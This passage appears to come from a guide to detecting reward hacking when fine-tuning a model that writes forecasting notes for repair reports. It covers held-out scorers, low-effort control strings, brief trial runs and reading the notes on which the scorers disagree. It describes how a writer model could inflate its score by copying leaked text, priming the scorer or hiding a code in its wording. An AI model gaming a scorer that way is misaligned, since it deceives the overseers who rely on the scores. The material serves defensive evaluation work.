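**The developers list the information that the writer has and the scorer lacks.** The logs contain part numbers, technicians' names and the depot's usual phrases, all of which may recur in the report. The writer could copy any of these, so the developers add the part numbers and common phrases to the scorer's prompt. They also check whether the writer could have had access to the final report, which would make encoding easier. If investigators could read the note before finishing their report, the developers withhold the note until the report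 is finished.

One defence is to test a simple string that forecasts nothing. The developers try "The report names a worn part and recommends a replacement" and, as a control, an equally long extract from the logs. The untrained model's notes give a lift of 0.30, the sentence 0.17 and the extract 0.12, so more than half of the notes' lift is available without a forecast. When the developers add the sentence to the scorer's prompt both with and without the note, the notes' lift falls to 0.15. They then search for better strings, and fine-tune a copy of the scorer without notes to look for priming that the search missed.

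One defence is to run a held-out scorer. A model from another developer calculates the lift on the same notes and gets 0.14. Since copied text could raise the lift under both scorers, mechanics also read a sample of the notes and choose the cause from five options. They are right 44% of the time.

**Train briefly.** The developers run a few hundred steps with the settings they plan to use for the full run, include plenty of hard cases and save regular checkpoints. The survey *No Free Checker* (2026) recommends a similar routine for robots, in which an unseen panel rescores the attempts that the training checker passed at each checkpoint. Here the results are:

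| Measure | Before training | After brief training |
|---|---|---|
| Lift, training scorer | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| Lift, held-out scorer | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Mechanics choose the right cause | 44% | 45% |

The training scorer's lift rose by 0.12, but the held-out scorer's lift rose by only 0.02, and the mechanics hardly benefited. The developers shouldn't start the full run yet.

**The developers read samples where the two scorers disagree.** They sort the notes by how far the training scorer's lift exceeds the held-out scorer's, then read those with the largest gaps alongside a random selection. If many contain the same odd phrase, they delete it and score the notes again. If the lift disappears, they have found the shortcut. If no phrase stands out, they paraphrase the notes to test for a code in the wording. They also read notes that scored well with both scorers but misled the mechanics, because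 those notes are more likely to contain copied text.

After a repair, the developers repeat the audit from the low-effort string onwards, with a new held-out scorer if the old one has influenced their choices. Finding no hacking in the brief run doesn't rule it out in the full run. In Beigi and colleagues' experiment, frequent hacking began only after about 160 steps, so a test of 100 steps would have missed it. The developers therefore keep up the held-out scoring and the reading throughout the full run.
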